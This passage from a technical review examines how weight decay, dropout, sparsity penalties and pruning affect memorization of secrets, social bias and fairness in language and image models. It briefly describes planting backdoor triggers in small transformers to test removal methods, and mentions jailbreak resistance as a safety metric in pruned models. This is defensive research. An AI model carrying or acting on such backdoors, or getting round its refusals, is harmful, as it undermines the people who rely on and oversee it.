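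Bordt and colleagues continued training the 124-million-parameter model just after it had seen the questions, using four different weight decay settings and keeping everything else the same. The stronger the decay, the faster the model forgot. Their plots cover 62,500 steps for a decay of 0.1 but only 120 for the setting with the fastest forgetting.

The update rule for AdamW helps explain why. If we apply it repeatedly, the final weights turn out to be a sum of the initial weights and all the later updates, with each contribution shrunk by every decay step that came after it. Between step $s$ and a later step $t$, the decay steps multiply a contribution by the cumulative weight decay

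$$W(s,t) = (1-\lambda\gamma_{s+1})(1-\lambda\gamma_{s+2})\cdots(1-\lambda\gamma_{t})$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$. Suppose the learning rate stays at 0.0004. With $\lambda = 0.1$, each step removes 0.004 percent of what remains, and after 25,000 steps the contribution of the initial weights has fallen to

$$(1-0.00004)^{25{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 37\%$$

With $\lambda = 1.0$, the result is

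$$(1-0.0004)^{25{,}000} \approx e^{-10} \approx 0.005\%$$

To fall below 1 percent, a contribution needs about 115,000 steps at the weaker setting and 11,500 at the stronger one.

In all four experiments, the model forgot the questions faster than this product shrank, so Bordt and colleagues use the product as a cautious estimate of how much a model could still retain. By this estimate, the 7-billion-weight model OLMo has probably forgotten the first 40 percent of its training data, and Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10 percent if its developers used a decay of 0.1. Bordt and colleagues call this analysis heuristic. The product does not count the indirect effect of an early update on all later training.

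Weight decay can't be the only cause of forgetting, though. When the researchers repeated the experiment without it, the product stayed at 1, so old contributions never shrank. The model still lost most of its advantage, but somewhat more slowly. A statistically significant difference remained after five further Chinchilla units. New updates evidently overwrite old ones, and decay speeds this up.

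Some of that speed-up may come from the higher effective learning rate that decay produces, which would let new text overwrite old text sooner. Bordt and colleagues changed the decay without adjusting the learning rate to compensate, so their experiment can't separate this effect from any direct effect of decay. They also warn that their results may not carry over to random strings or identifying information, which matter most for privacy.

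### A step-by-step account of memorization in Pythia

Eichin and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. They split each training update into parts, one for each training sequence and one for weight decay, and calculated how each part changed the model's loss on a memorized sequence $x$:

$$\mathcal{I}^{\rho}(x) = -\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert u^{\rho}\rVert\,\cos\big(\Phi(x),u^{\rho}\big)$$

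Here $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged over the update, and $u^\rho$ is the part of the update from source $\rho$. AdamW subtracts this part from the weights. When the cosine, called alignment, is positive, that part of the update lowers the loss on $x$ and strengthens the memory, and when it is negative, it weakens the memory.

Eichin and colleagues sampled 32 "recited" sequences, which a Pythia model had memorized and which occurred more than five times in its training data. They compared these with 32 "recollected" sequences, which the model had memorized after five or fewer occurrences, and with two groups of 32 that it had not memorized. Pythia's developers did not release the running averages that AdamW uses, so the researchers simulated one update at each saved copy of the model, estimating one of the averages and leaving out the other.

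In the billion-weight model, both weight decay and the rest of the training data tended to weaken the memorization of recited sequences, which would explain why they have to appear many times in training to be memorized. Recollected sequences were weakened much less. The weakening faded in larger models, and in the largest ones, up to 6.9 billion weights, weight decay on average made memorized text slightly more likely.

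Bordt and colleagues varied the decay setting and tracked its effects over many steps, while Eichin and colleagues kept it at 0.01 and measured the immediate effect of single steps. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict. A decay step could slightly strengthen a memory at that moment and still help later text overwrite it by keeping the weights small.

The studies also used different models and samples. Bordt and colleagues varied weight decay only in a model with 124 million parameters, and in the smaller Pythia models decay also counteracted memorization. Eichin and colleagues chose their sequences from those still memorized after training, so any that decay had completely erased would be missing from their sample.

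The Pythia result therefore doesn't refute the finding that stronger decay speeds forgetting, but it is a reason not to assume the effect is as large in bigger models. A direct test would be to plant secrets in a large model's training data and train the model several times, changing only the decay setting.

### Whether regularizers protect secrets

In earlier work, Carlini and colleagues tested whether ordinary regularization stops a model from leaking secrets. They trained a small LSTM, an older type of network, with about 600,000 weights on 5 megabytes of financial news, to which they added one sentence containing a social security number. Given the opening of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the model completed the number.

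On the full dataset the model was too small to overfit, so weight decay made no difference. The researchers then trained it on 5 percent of the data, where it did overfit. An L2 penalty reduced the overfitting but had no effect on the canary's exposure. They also trained ten models at each of several dropout rates from 0 to 90 percent and found no statistically significant reduction in memorization.

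Differentially private training did reduce memorization, cutting exposure from 31 to between 1.1 and 3.2. It limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise, so that no single example can change the weights much. It also raised test loss from 1.17 to between 1.26 and 1.69, depending on the amount of noise, and made training take 10 to 100 times as long.

Repetition is one likely reason weight decay failed here but sped up forgetting for Bordt and colleagues. When a model makes many passes over a small dataset, the canary keeps recurring, so decay never has long to act. In their experiment, the planted questions stopped appearing and new text took their place.

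Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, compared a wider range of methods on small transformers. They planted two kinds of unwanted sequence in the training data: "noise", in which they slightly altered some of the numbers or tokens, and "backdoors", in which a trigger makes the model repeat a fixed token. They then tested three regularizers:

- Spectral norm regularization penalizes weight matrices that amplify small differences in the input.
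- Loss truncation skips the examples that the model predicts worst.
- Example-tied dropout reserves some weights for individual examples and deletes those weights after training.

They also tried fine-tuning on clean data and "unlearning" methods, which find and remove the weights responsible for memorized text. The table shows some of their results for models trained on number sequences.

| Method | Noise memorized | Accuracy (noise) | Backdoors memorized | Accuracy (backdoors) |
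|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added method | 34.7% | 97.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% |
| Spectral norm regularization | 0.05% | 96.8% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Loss truncation | 12.0% | 95.3% | 99.2% | 96.5% |
| Example-tied dropout | 0% | 41.6% | 0.2% | 36.4% |
| Fine-tuning on corrected and other clean data | 0% | 97.0% | 0% | 97.0% |
| BalancedSubnet (unlearning) | 0.06% | 96.1% | 0% | 96.8% |

Spectral norm regularization nearly eliminated the memorized noise but had no effect on the backdoors. Example-tied dropout removed both but ruined the model. Fine-tuning worked well in these tests, but on language models it took about an hour, compared with a minute and a half for BalancedSubnet in the noise experiment. On the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, BalancedSubnet cut memorization of a set of known sequences from 89 to 7 percent but raised perplexity from 19.5 to 22.7.

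Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that regularizers can't reliably prevent memorization, but one of their own results fits this poorly. In small language models with backdoors, they report that spectral norm regularization reduced memorization from 100 percent to 17 percent and loss truncation reduced it to 14 percent, and perplexity improved in both cases. Every small model in the study also used an L2 penalty, so their comparison doesn't measure the effect of weight decay itself.

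### Repeated data and newer evidence

The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) still described the influence of training settings, including regularization, on memorization as "poorly understood". The subject has since become more pressing because high-quality text is running short, which gives developers a reason to train on the same text several times.

Training repeatedly on the same data calls for much stronger weight decay than the usual 0.1. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the best setting was 1.6 for a 300-million-weight model that made 16 passes over its data and 3.2 for a 1.4-billion-weight model that made 8. At a learning rate of 0.0004, a decay of 3.2 would shrink an old update's contribution to the weights to 37 percent of its original size in about 780 steps, compared with 25,000 steps at 0.1. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*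 (2026) also needed settings as high as 1.6 for a small model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* trained a conventional billion-weight model for 96 passes over a billion tokens and found that removing weight decay severely worsened its validation loss and test scores.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay smoothly reduces overfitting from repeated data, but that strong decay also raises the loss in one-pass training. A developer tuning for validation loss would therefore pick weak decay for fresh data and strong decay for repeated data, which might change how much the model memorizes. But these results concern validation loss, and Carlini and colleagues found that overfitting and exposure don't always rise and fall together, so the results don't establish that strong decay protects secrets.

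The risk of memorization is greater in fine-tuning, where repeating training examples is normal. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes models whose test accuracy stays stable while their perplexity on test data rises rapidly and their protection of private data gets worse, so monitoring only accuracy would miss the problem. Standard regularizers may not solve it. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model learning a programming task still overfit, and its test performance fell, despite a search over weight decays from 0 to 0.5 and dropout rates from 0.05 to 0.5.

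Methods designed to limit memorization have done better. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) monitored how many short word sequences a model reproduced from its fine-tuning data. Stopping training when this score crossed a threshold halved memorization with little drop in performance. Adding a penalty on such sequences to the loss function was more effective, leaving average memorization at 5.45 percent, with a performance gap of 4.95 percent.

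*Apertus* (2025) used a "Goldfish loss" in pretraining, which leaves selected tokens out of the main loss so that the model is never trained to predict a whole passage without gaps. It found no verbatim recall of test passages that the models had seen up to 128 times, even when they were prompted with openings as long as 5,000 tokens. In both cases the aim was to reduce memorization, so these results don't show how weight decay or dropout affects it when an engineer adds them for another reason.

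### Why dropout left one-pass pretraining

One-pass pretraining causes little overfitting, so dropout mainly hurts performance by training the model with some activations missing. Liu and colleagues found that the harm grew with the dropout rate. Models trained with dropout for only the first 35 percent of training still performed worse than models trained without it.

They also studied how dropout affects the way a model stores facts. They pretrained BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, with and without dropout, then tried to replace facts in each version. For example, an edit might make the model give the wrong capital for a country. They tested whether each edit also held for phrasings they had not used to make it.

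MEND, an editing method that changes the model's weights, succeeded slightly but significantly more often on models pretrained without dropout. ReFT, which changes the model's internal representations instead of its weights, worked about equally well on models pretrained with and without dropout.

Liu and colleagues conjecture that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, because it discourages reliance on any one combination of activations. Editing one copy would then leave the others intact. If this is right, a memorized phone number could also be harder to remove from a model trained with dropout.

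The evidence for the conjecture is indirect, because the researchers measured how easily they could change facts and did not locate the copies. They also did not test verbatim memorization, so their results don't show whether removing dropout from pretraining made models leak more or less of their training data. Dropout may return in another form where data are scarce. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) proposes a version for training on limited specialist text, where too much repetition eventually makes a model worse.

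### The cost to rare facts

Some true and useful facts appear in only one or two training documents. One long-standing explanation of memorization, which Eichin and colleagues mention, is that models need it to learn rare cases like these. A loss term that suppresses memorization may therefore also remove knowledge.

Cumulative decay can erase rare facts while common ones survive. Suppose again that the learning rate is 0.0004, and that each appearance of a fact adds an update of the same size. A common fact that appears every 1,000 steps builds up the equivalent of about 25 fresh updates at $\lambda = 0.1$, and about 3 at $\lambda = 1.0$. A fact that appeared once, 100,000 steps before the end of training, retains 1.8 percent of one update at $\lambda = 0.1$ and practically nothing at $\lambda = 1.0$. A private phone number that appeared once would fade at the same rate, since decay doesn't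 depend on what an update taught the model.

Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can affect the model, so it can keep the model from learning a fact that appears only once as well as from memorizing a secret. Loss truncation drops the examples that the model predicts worst, which may include rare facts as well as errors. Pruning, which deletes weights from a trained network, raises a related concern about rare groups of people.

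The evidence that weight decay makes models lose rare facts is incomplete. The singular-value analysis by Kobayashi and colleagues implies that decay removes weak patterns first, and these may include rare facts. In Pythia, however, decay mainly reduced memorization of frequently repeated sequences and had little effect on the rare ones that the model had memorized. Those rare sequences had already survived training, so they can't show how many others were lost. To find out, researchers could plant rare facts and random secrets in the training data, train matched models at several decay settings, and ask about the facts in several phrasings. If a model lost both the secrets and the facts, an extraction test alone would show the improvement in privacy but miss the loss of the facts.

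## Social bias under dropout and weight decay

In an early experiment, dropout affected the stereotypes a model learned, although later tests have given conflicting results. We might not expect this effect if regularizers mainly remove weak patterns, because stereotypes are often repeated in the training data. A private phone number may appear there only once, but a huge number of sentences pair nurses with "she", and a model can learn that association without memorizing any single sentence.

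### Dropout in BERT and ALBERT

In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied BERT and ALBERT, a smaller relative that reuses the same weights across its layers. BERT's developers trained it with dropout, while the public ALBERT models use none. Webster and colleagues suspected that dropout might weaken stereotypes by interrupting attention, which reinforces associations between words in a sentence.

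They measured the link between gender and other concepts in four ways:

- Coreference: The model reads a sentence containing a pronoun and two people, one of them identified by occupation, and decides whom the pronoun refers to. The score is the correlation between how readily the model links "she" to an occupation and the share of women in that occupation in US labor statistics.
- Sentence similarity: The model rates how similar "A man is walking" is to "A nurse is walking", then does the same with "A woman is walking". The score is the correlation between the difference in ratings and the share of women in the occupation.
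- Biographies: The model reads a biography from the web and picks the person's profession. The score is a slope that shows how much the accuracy gap between women and men changes with the share of women in the profession.
- DisCo (short for "discovery of correlations"): The model fills the blank in sentences such as "Maria studied [BLANK] at college". The score is the average number of words per sentence template that the model suggests significantly more often for one gender. One version uses first names, and the other uses nouns such as "the poetess".

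A lower score is better on all four. DisCo tests the pretrained model directly, while the other three test it after further training on the task.

BERT has one dropout rate for attention weights and another for hidden activations, both normally 0.10. Webster and colleagues trained the public BERT Large, which already had a million steps of training, for 100,000 more steps on Wikipedia. They tried 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 for each rate and reported the combination with the lowest gendered correlations, which was 0.15 for attention and 0.20 for hidden activations. For ALBERT Large they tried 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, and 0.05 was best.

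| Measure | BERT Large, public | BERT Large, more dropout | ALBERT Large, public | ALBERT Large, dropout added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference correlation | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Similarity correlation | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Biography slope | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| DisCo, nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| DisCo, names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Coreference accuracy | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
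| Similarity accuracy | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Biography accuracy | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

In BERT, dropout reduced every measure of gendered correlation except the biography slope, but it also made the model worse at resolving pronouns. In ALBERT, dropout cut the coreference correlation by more than half and hardly changed accuracy, but it raised both DisCo scores.

ALBERT is the better example of a change in bias that accuracy doesn't reveal. An engineer who tuned its dropout by accuracy would see that dropout lowered the score by about one point and set the rate back to zero, without learning that this made the model rely more on stereotypes to resolve pronouns. Webster and colleagues recommended keeping dropout for this reason, though most developers have since removed it from pretraining.

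Part of the improvement in BERT remained after fine-tuning. As the models learned the similarity task, their gendered correlations rose along with their accuracy, but they stayed lower in the high-dropout model than in the public one. When the researchers froze most of the layers, so that the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining, the high-dropout model's accuracy fell. They concluded that dropout had probably removed some useful features too.

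### Weaknesses in the comparison

Webster and colleagues chose the dropout rates using the same bias measures they then reported, which tends to exaggerate an effect. Suppose dropout did nothing and scores for the nine BERT settings differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.08 (the spread they report for the high-dropout model's coreference correlation). The lowest score would then be about 0.12 below the mean on average. The actual drop was 0.27, so selection may have inflated the result but probably doesn't explain all of it.

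However, that spread comes from five runs of the task training, all starting from the same pretrained model. It doesn't measure how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the extra 100,000 steps with a different seed.

More seriously, the baseline figures come from the public models, which did not have the extra training steps. The high-dropout BERT therefore differs from its baseline in both dropout and amount of training, and either could have changed its gendered associations. The grid included a run with both dropout rates left at 0.10, which would have been a matched baseline, but the published table doesn't give its scores.

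Some of BERT's apparent improvement could come from the model getting worse at the task, since its accuracy also fell and a model that resolved pronouns at random would have a coreference correlation of zero. This explanation doesn't work well for ALBERT, whose correlation fell by 0.29 while its accuracy fell by only 0.01.

### Later tests on more models

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, tried dropout on the smaller "base" versions of BERT and ALBERT, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) and the small version of GPT-2. They used Webster and colleagues' dropout rates for BERT and ALBERT, but only 2,000 extra training steps. They evaluated the models with three common tests.

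The first, SEAT, examines the model's internal representations. It takes two sets of words, such as male and female terms, and checks whether one set is closer than the other to a concept such as "career" or "family". For a word or sentence $w$, let $s(w)$ be its average cosine similarity to the male terms minus its average similarity to the female terms. If $X$ and $Y$ are two sets of concept words, the effect size is

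$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

An effect size of zero means that neither concept is closer to one gender than the other.

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs use the model's predictions instead. Both give the percentage of cases in which the model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart, so 50 percent is neutral. StereoSet also has a language score, the percentage of cases in which the model assigns a higher probability to a meaningful sentence than to a nonsensical one. The table shows the results for gender before and after training with increased dropout.

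| Model | SEAT effect size | StereoSet (%) | CrowS-Pairs (%) | Language score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.62 → 0.77 | 60.3 → 60.7 | 57.3 → 55.3 | 84.2 → 83.0 |
| ALBERT | 0.62 → 0.70 | 59.9 → 58.4 | 48.1 → 51.5 | 89.8 → 77.1 |
| RoBERTa | 0.94 → 1.07 | 66.3 → 66.3 | 60.2 → 59.4 | 88.9 → 88.8 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 → 0.48 | 62.7 → 63.4 | 56.9 → 57.6 | 91.0 → 90.4 |

SEAT scores got worse in all four models. Scores on the other two tests changed by less than two points in almost every case, and not always in the same direction. When Meade and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds, BERT's average StereoSet score was 60.27, almost the same as its original score.

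The results for race were just as mixed. SEAT scores improved in BERT and GPT-2 but worsened in ALBERT and RoBERTa. On StereoSet, ALBERT's race score fell from 57.5 to 52.0, closer to the ideal of 50, but its language modeling score also fell by nearly 13 points. Meade and colleagues point out that a model choosing at random would score 50, so a model can appear less biased because it has become a worse language model.

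As in the earlier study, the baselines had no extra training, and another experiment suggests that this matters. Meade and colleagues also tried counterfactual data augmentation, which swaps gendered words in the training text so that, for example, a sentence about a doctor appears with both "he" and "she". Like the dropout models, these models trained for 2,000 steps on Wikipedia, and the results of the two methods were often nearly identical. GPT-2's effect size rose to 0.480 with swapped words and 0.476 with dropout. ALBERT's language score fell to 77.11 with swapped words and 77.05 with dropout.

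Swapping pronouns and raising dropout have little in common except the additional training. The most likely explanation is that this training caused most of these changes, which would make them weak evidence about the effect of dropout. A run with the same extra steps but the original text and dropout rate would show whether this is right.

In *FairPy*, Viswanath and Zhang (2023) retrained BERT and GPT-2 with altered dropout and got the opposite result on a test of representations. The average effect size on WEAT, the word-level test on which SEAT is based, fell from 1.13 to 0.68 in BERT and from 1.15 to 0.80 in GPT-2. StereoSet scores got worse, rising from 56.3 to 59.7 percent in BERT and from 47.9 to 58.4 percent in GPT-2. But they retrained on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses and also swapped gendered words in those reviews, so we can't tell how much of any change came from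 dropout.

### How measures of the same bias can disagree

Some disagreement is expected because SEAT measures whether a model represents gender and occupation as close together, while the coreference test measures whether that closeness affects the model's decisions. A model that kept the association but relied on grammar whenever the grammar was clear would do badly on SEAT and well on coreference.

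Webster and colleagues make a similar point about the biography test, the only measure that didn't change in either of their models. A model with no concept of gender would by definition score zero on the other three tests. Doing well on the biography test requires equal accuracy for women and men, which may depend on information about how differently people describe them. Removing information about gender could therefore improve a model's score on one test without changing its score on another. The researchers also warn that the biography data contain labeling errors.

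Tests of the same type can also give different results. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) compared StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs on 19 models, including several trained with extra dropout. The rank correlation between the two tests was only 0.33, where 1 would mean they ranked the models identically. Correcting faulty test sentences, such as those about age instead of gender, raised the correlation to 0.45.

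They then sorted the sentences by kind of stereotype. Roles and behaviors, such as who washes the dishes, made up 53.5 percent of CrowS-Pairs but only 22 percent of StereoSet, which had more sentences about attitudes and beliefs. When they gave each kind of stereotype equal weight in both tests, the correlation rose to 0.67.

Two accurate bias tests can give opposite results for dropout if they contain different mixes of sentences. Suppose that dropout lowers the rate of stereotyped choices from 70 to 60 percent for sentences about roles but raises it from 55 to 62 percent for sentences about attitudes. In a test with 60 percent role sentences and 40 percent attitude sentences, the overall rate would fall from 64 to 60.8 percent. In a test with 20 percent role sentences and 80 percent attitude sentences, it would rise from 58 to 61.6 percent.

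The same test can give different results depending on how researchers run it. For the unmodified small GPT-2, Viswanath and Zhang report a gender score of 47.9 on StereoSet, while Meade and colleagues report 62.7. That difference is larger than any effect of dropout on gender scores in either study. Small samples also add noise. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 examples about religion, so BERT's apparently large improvement on them with dropout, from 62.9 to 55.2 percent, is a net change of eight answers.

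Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found some support for the original result on their corrected sentences. The public BERT Large scored 57.6 on CrowS-Pairs and 65.0 on StereoSet, while a version trained from scratch with dropout debiasing scored 52.7 and 57.3. Training from scratch avoids the problem of extra training steps on top of a finished model. The smaller BERT had the dropout treatment only after pretraining, and its CrowS-Pairs score barely changed while its StereoSet score rose from 62.2 to 65.0. Dropout may therefore reduce gender stereotypes when a large BERT trains with it for long enough, but there is no good evidence that the effect holds across models, groups and tests.

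### Weight decay and differences between groups

The best recent data on weight decay come from image classifiers. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (February 2026) compares an L2 penalty, an L1 penalty and no penalty on seven datasets, using ResNet-18, a small image network. Four measures of fairness appear in the comparison:

- accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy;
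- the gap in accuracy between groups;
- demographic parity, which compares how often the model gives each answer for each group;
- equalized odds, which makes the same comparison among people whose correct answer is the same.

For the two skin-disease datasets, the first two measures use AUC instead of accuracy. AUC scores how well the model ranks malignant cases above benign ones.

Tuned L2 weight decay made little difference. In 21 of the 28 comparisons between training with weight decay and training with no penalty (four measures on seven datasets), the results differed by less than half a point. Most of the larger differences were no bigger than the variation between repeated runs. For example, on the skin-lesion image dataset HAM10000, weight decay widened the gap between age groups by 0.69 points, but the gap's standard deviation across runs was about two points.

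L1 had larger effects. Compared with L2, it widened the gap between groups on five of the seven datasets, though often only slightly. The clearest case was Fitz17k, where the gap between light and dark skin types rose from 2.9 to 4.7 points, and the score for the worse-off group fell from 88.4 to 79.8. Overall performance fell by about as much, so L1 mostly made the classifier worse for everyone. Demographic parity and equalized odds nevertheless improved, so the model would have seemed fairer if judged by those two measures alone.

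L1 had the opposite effect on Waterbirds, a dataset whose "groups" are photographs with land or water backgrounds. It narrowed the gap from 2.9 to 1.3 points, but only because overall accuracy fell about eight points.

These results are reassuring about ordinary amounts of L2 weight decay, but the researchers tested values only up to 0.01. They also chose settings based on accuracy in each group. Someone who tuned only for average accuracy might pick a setting with a larger gap between groups.

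Much stronger regularization can matter when a network is large enough to fit its training data perfectly. Such a network makes no training errors on any group, so a method that focuses training on the group with the most errors has no group to single out. The network can still do badly on new examples from a small group. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed one such method, GroupDRO, and found that it greatly improved accuracy for the worst-off group when combined with an unusually strong L2 penalty or early stopping. Strong regularization did not fix that group's poor accuracy under ordinary training, which minimizes the average error.

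GroupDRO had no such advantage in the 2026 benchmark, which used weaker penalties. On the CelebA photographs, accuracy for the worse-off group was 83.5 percent with GroupDRO and 83.8 percent with well-tuned ordinary training. The effect of regularization on a small group therefore depends on both the main loss and the strength of the penalty.

### A penalty aimed directly at bias

If an engineer wants to reduce bias, a term designed to do so should work better than a side effect of dropout. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, tested one in LSTM language models. These models represent each word by an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The researchers took pairs such as "man" and "woman", subtracted one embedding from the other, and found the directions that best captured the differences. They then added this term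 to the loss:

$$\lambda\,\lVert NB\rVert_F^2$$

The rows of $N$ are the embeddings of words that should be gender-neutral, and the columns of $B$ are the gender directions. The term is the sum of the squared entries of their product, so it is zero when none of these embeddings has a component along a gender direction.

To measure the effect, Bordia and Bowman had each model generate about a million tokens of text. For every word $w$, they compared how often it occurred near female and male terms:

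$$\text{bias}(w) = \log\frac{P(w\mid f)}{P(w\mid m)}$$

A score of zero means the word is equally likely to appear near either. The table shows the average absolute score when they counted the ten words on each side.

| Training text | No penalty | Best coefficient tested | Coefficient of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.74 | 0.63 (at 0.01) | 0.84 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.70 | 0.61 (at 0.01) | 0.74 |
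| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.51 | 0.34 (at 0.5) | 0.62 |

If the logarithm is natural, a score of 0.51 means that a typical word is about 1.7 times as likely to appear near words for one gender as near words for the other, and a score of 0.34 means about 1.4 times.

The penalty reduced bias up to a point, but at a coefficient of 1.0 all three models were more biased than with no penalty. Bordia and Bowman suggest that training had become unstable. On Penn Treebank, perplexity barely changed, from 62.56 with no penalty to 62.63 at a coefficient of 1.0, so an engineer who raised the coefficient that far and checked only perplexity would have missed the increase in bias.

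The measured benefit also depended on how the researchers counted nearby words. Their second method included distant words but gave them less weight. In the CNN/Daily Mail model, a coefficient of 0.5 lowered the average score from 0.51 to 0.34 by the first method but raised it from 0.43 to 0.79 by the second. The penalty applied only to the embeddings of input words, so the model could still learn gender associations in its other weights.

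Direct penalties change the measures they target more than ordinary weight decay does. The 2026 benchmark includes GapReg, a term that penalizes an image classifier for treating groups differently. On CelebA, GapReg raised the equalized-odds score from 81.9 to 93.9, where 100 is perfect, while L2 weight decay changed it by only a quarter of a point. Although GapReg made the model fairer by this measure, it lowered overall accuracy by about one point and accuracy for the worse-off group by 0.6 points.

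### How far the results extend to chat models

None of these experiments varied dropout, weight decay or a bias penalty in a present-day chat model. The dropout studies used BERT, related models and GPT-2, the direct penalty on word embeddings was tested on LSTMs, and the weight decay comparison used image classifiers. The 2026 benchmark also found accuracy gaps between groups in recent models that read both images and text, such as Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 4 Scout. But it tested these models as released, so it can't show whether a regularizer contributed to the gaps.

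To repeat the original dropout experiment on a modern model, researchers would have to vary dropout during fine-tuning instead of pretraining. Chat models are also trained on examples of how to respond to people, which may change their answers about gender far more than dropout does. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs compare the probabilities a model assigns to prewritten sentences, and these may not predict what a chat model writes in a full reply. The coreference test is easier to adapt because a researcher can ask a chat model whom "she" refers to and compare its answers across occupations.

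## Sparsity penalties, expert balancing and contrastive losses

Researchers have tested whether dropout and weight decay affect stereotypes, but they have seldom run such tests on sparsity penalties, contrastive losses, or the losses that balance work among a model's sub-networks. Engineers use all three, but most of the evidence about them comes from related experiments, such as those on pruning.

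### Why pruning is only indirect evidence about penalties

An L1 penalty and pruning both leave a network with many zero weights, but in different ways. The penalty acts throughout training, so the remaining weights can adjust as others shrink. Pruning deletes the weights that a rule scores as least important, often the smallest ones.

In the earlier two-input example, L1 training led to the weights (0, 0.5), which fit the data perfectly. Deleting the smaller weight from the L2 solution (0.2, 0.4) instead gives (0, 0.4), which makes every prediction 20 percent too small. Further training would bring 0.4 back up to about 0.5, so the result also depends on whether pruning happens during or after training. A penalty on activations differs even more from pruning because it deletes no weights, and different inputs can still use different neurons.

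There is little direct evidence on L1. In the 2026 fairness benchmark, it mostly made image classifiers worse for everyone. In language models, Cetin and colleagues found that at their recommended coefficient, more than 30 percent of feed-forward neurons stayed inactive for a whole training step, or about a million tokens. Stronger penalties left more neurons inactive. The researchers saw no clear effect on downstream performance, but average scores on reasoning tasks can't show whether an inactive neuron is useless or responds to something very rare.

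### What pruned image classifiers lose

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned image classifiers gradually during training. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to separate the effects of pruning from chance. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, deleting half the weights lowered accuracy from 76.7 to 75.9 percent, and deleting 90 percent lowered it to 72.6 percent.

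The losses were uneven across categories. The researchers tested whether each category's accuracy had changed by a different amount than overall accuracy. The difference was statistically significant for 68 categories at 30 percent pruning, 170 at 50 percent and 637 at 90 percent. At their threshold of 0.05, about 50 categories would pass by chance, so the evidence is weak for light pruning but not for heavy pruning.

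At 90 percent pruning, the networks' most common answer changed for about a tenth of the test images. Unpruned networks also struggled with these images, classifying only 40 percent of them correctly. The researchers had 85 people examine a sample of affected and unaffected images. About 44 percent of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, and 20 percent had a wrong or inadequate label. Each figure was 9 percent for the unaffected images. Pruning therefore removes some real knowledge about difficult cases and probably some memorized errors.

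A second study, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020), examined whether these losses fall on particular groups of people. The researchers trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA photographs. Blond women make up 14 percent of the training set and blond men 0.85 percent. Pruning 95 percent of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7 to 93.4 percent. The table converts the study's relative changes into error rates.

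| Error rate | Men, unpruned | Men, pruned | Women, unpruned | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond people labeled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Blond people labeled non-blond | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.37% | 2.95% | 7.15% | 8.91% |

Pruning clearly changed how the networks treated men and women, but which group it harmed more depends on the measure. The researchers emphasize false positives, which rose by 50 percent for men but only 6 percent for women. Among older men, false positives doubled. False negatives rose by 40 percent for women and 8 percent for men. Total errors rose by about a quarter in both groups, but women's error rate was already higher, so the gap widened from 4.8 to 6.0 percentage points.

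*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) distinguishes systematic bias, which is consistent errors in a model's output, from category bias, which is violations of fairness measures for protected groups. The pruned networks showed systematic bias because they missed blond hair more often in both men and women. They also showed category bias, since the increase was larger for women.

### Pruned language models

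Engineers usually prune a large language model once, after training. Two common methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, run sample text through the model to estimate which weights matter least. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) used both to remove half the weights from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In the "free" version, the deleted weights can be anywhere in a matrix, while the "2:4" version deletes two of every four neighboring weights, a pattern that hardware can process faster.

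The table shows the percentage of the original model's score that remained after pruning. "Safety" combines resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), refusal of harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. "Truthfulness" combines factual errors with sycophancy, so it measures both accuracy and honesty.

| Model and method | Knowledge | Truthfulness | Safety | Fairness |
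|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Wanda, free | 84 | 89 | 101 | 85 |
| Llama, Wanda, 2:4 | 61 | 56 | 96 | 94 |
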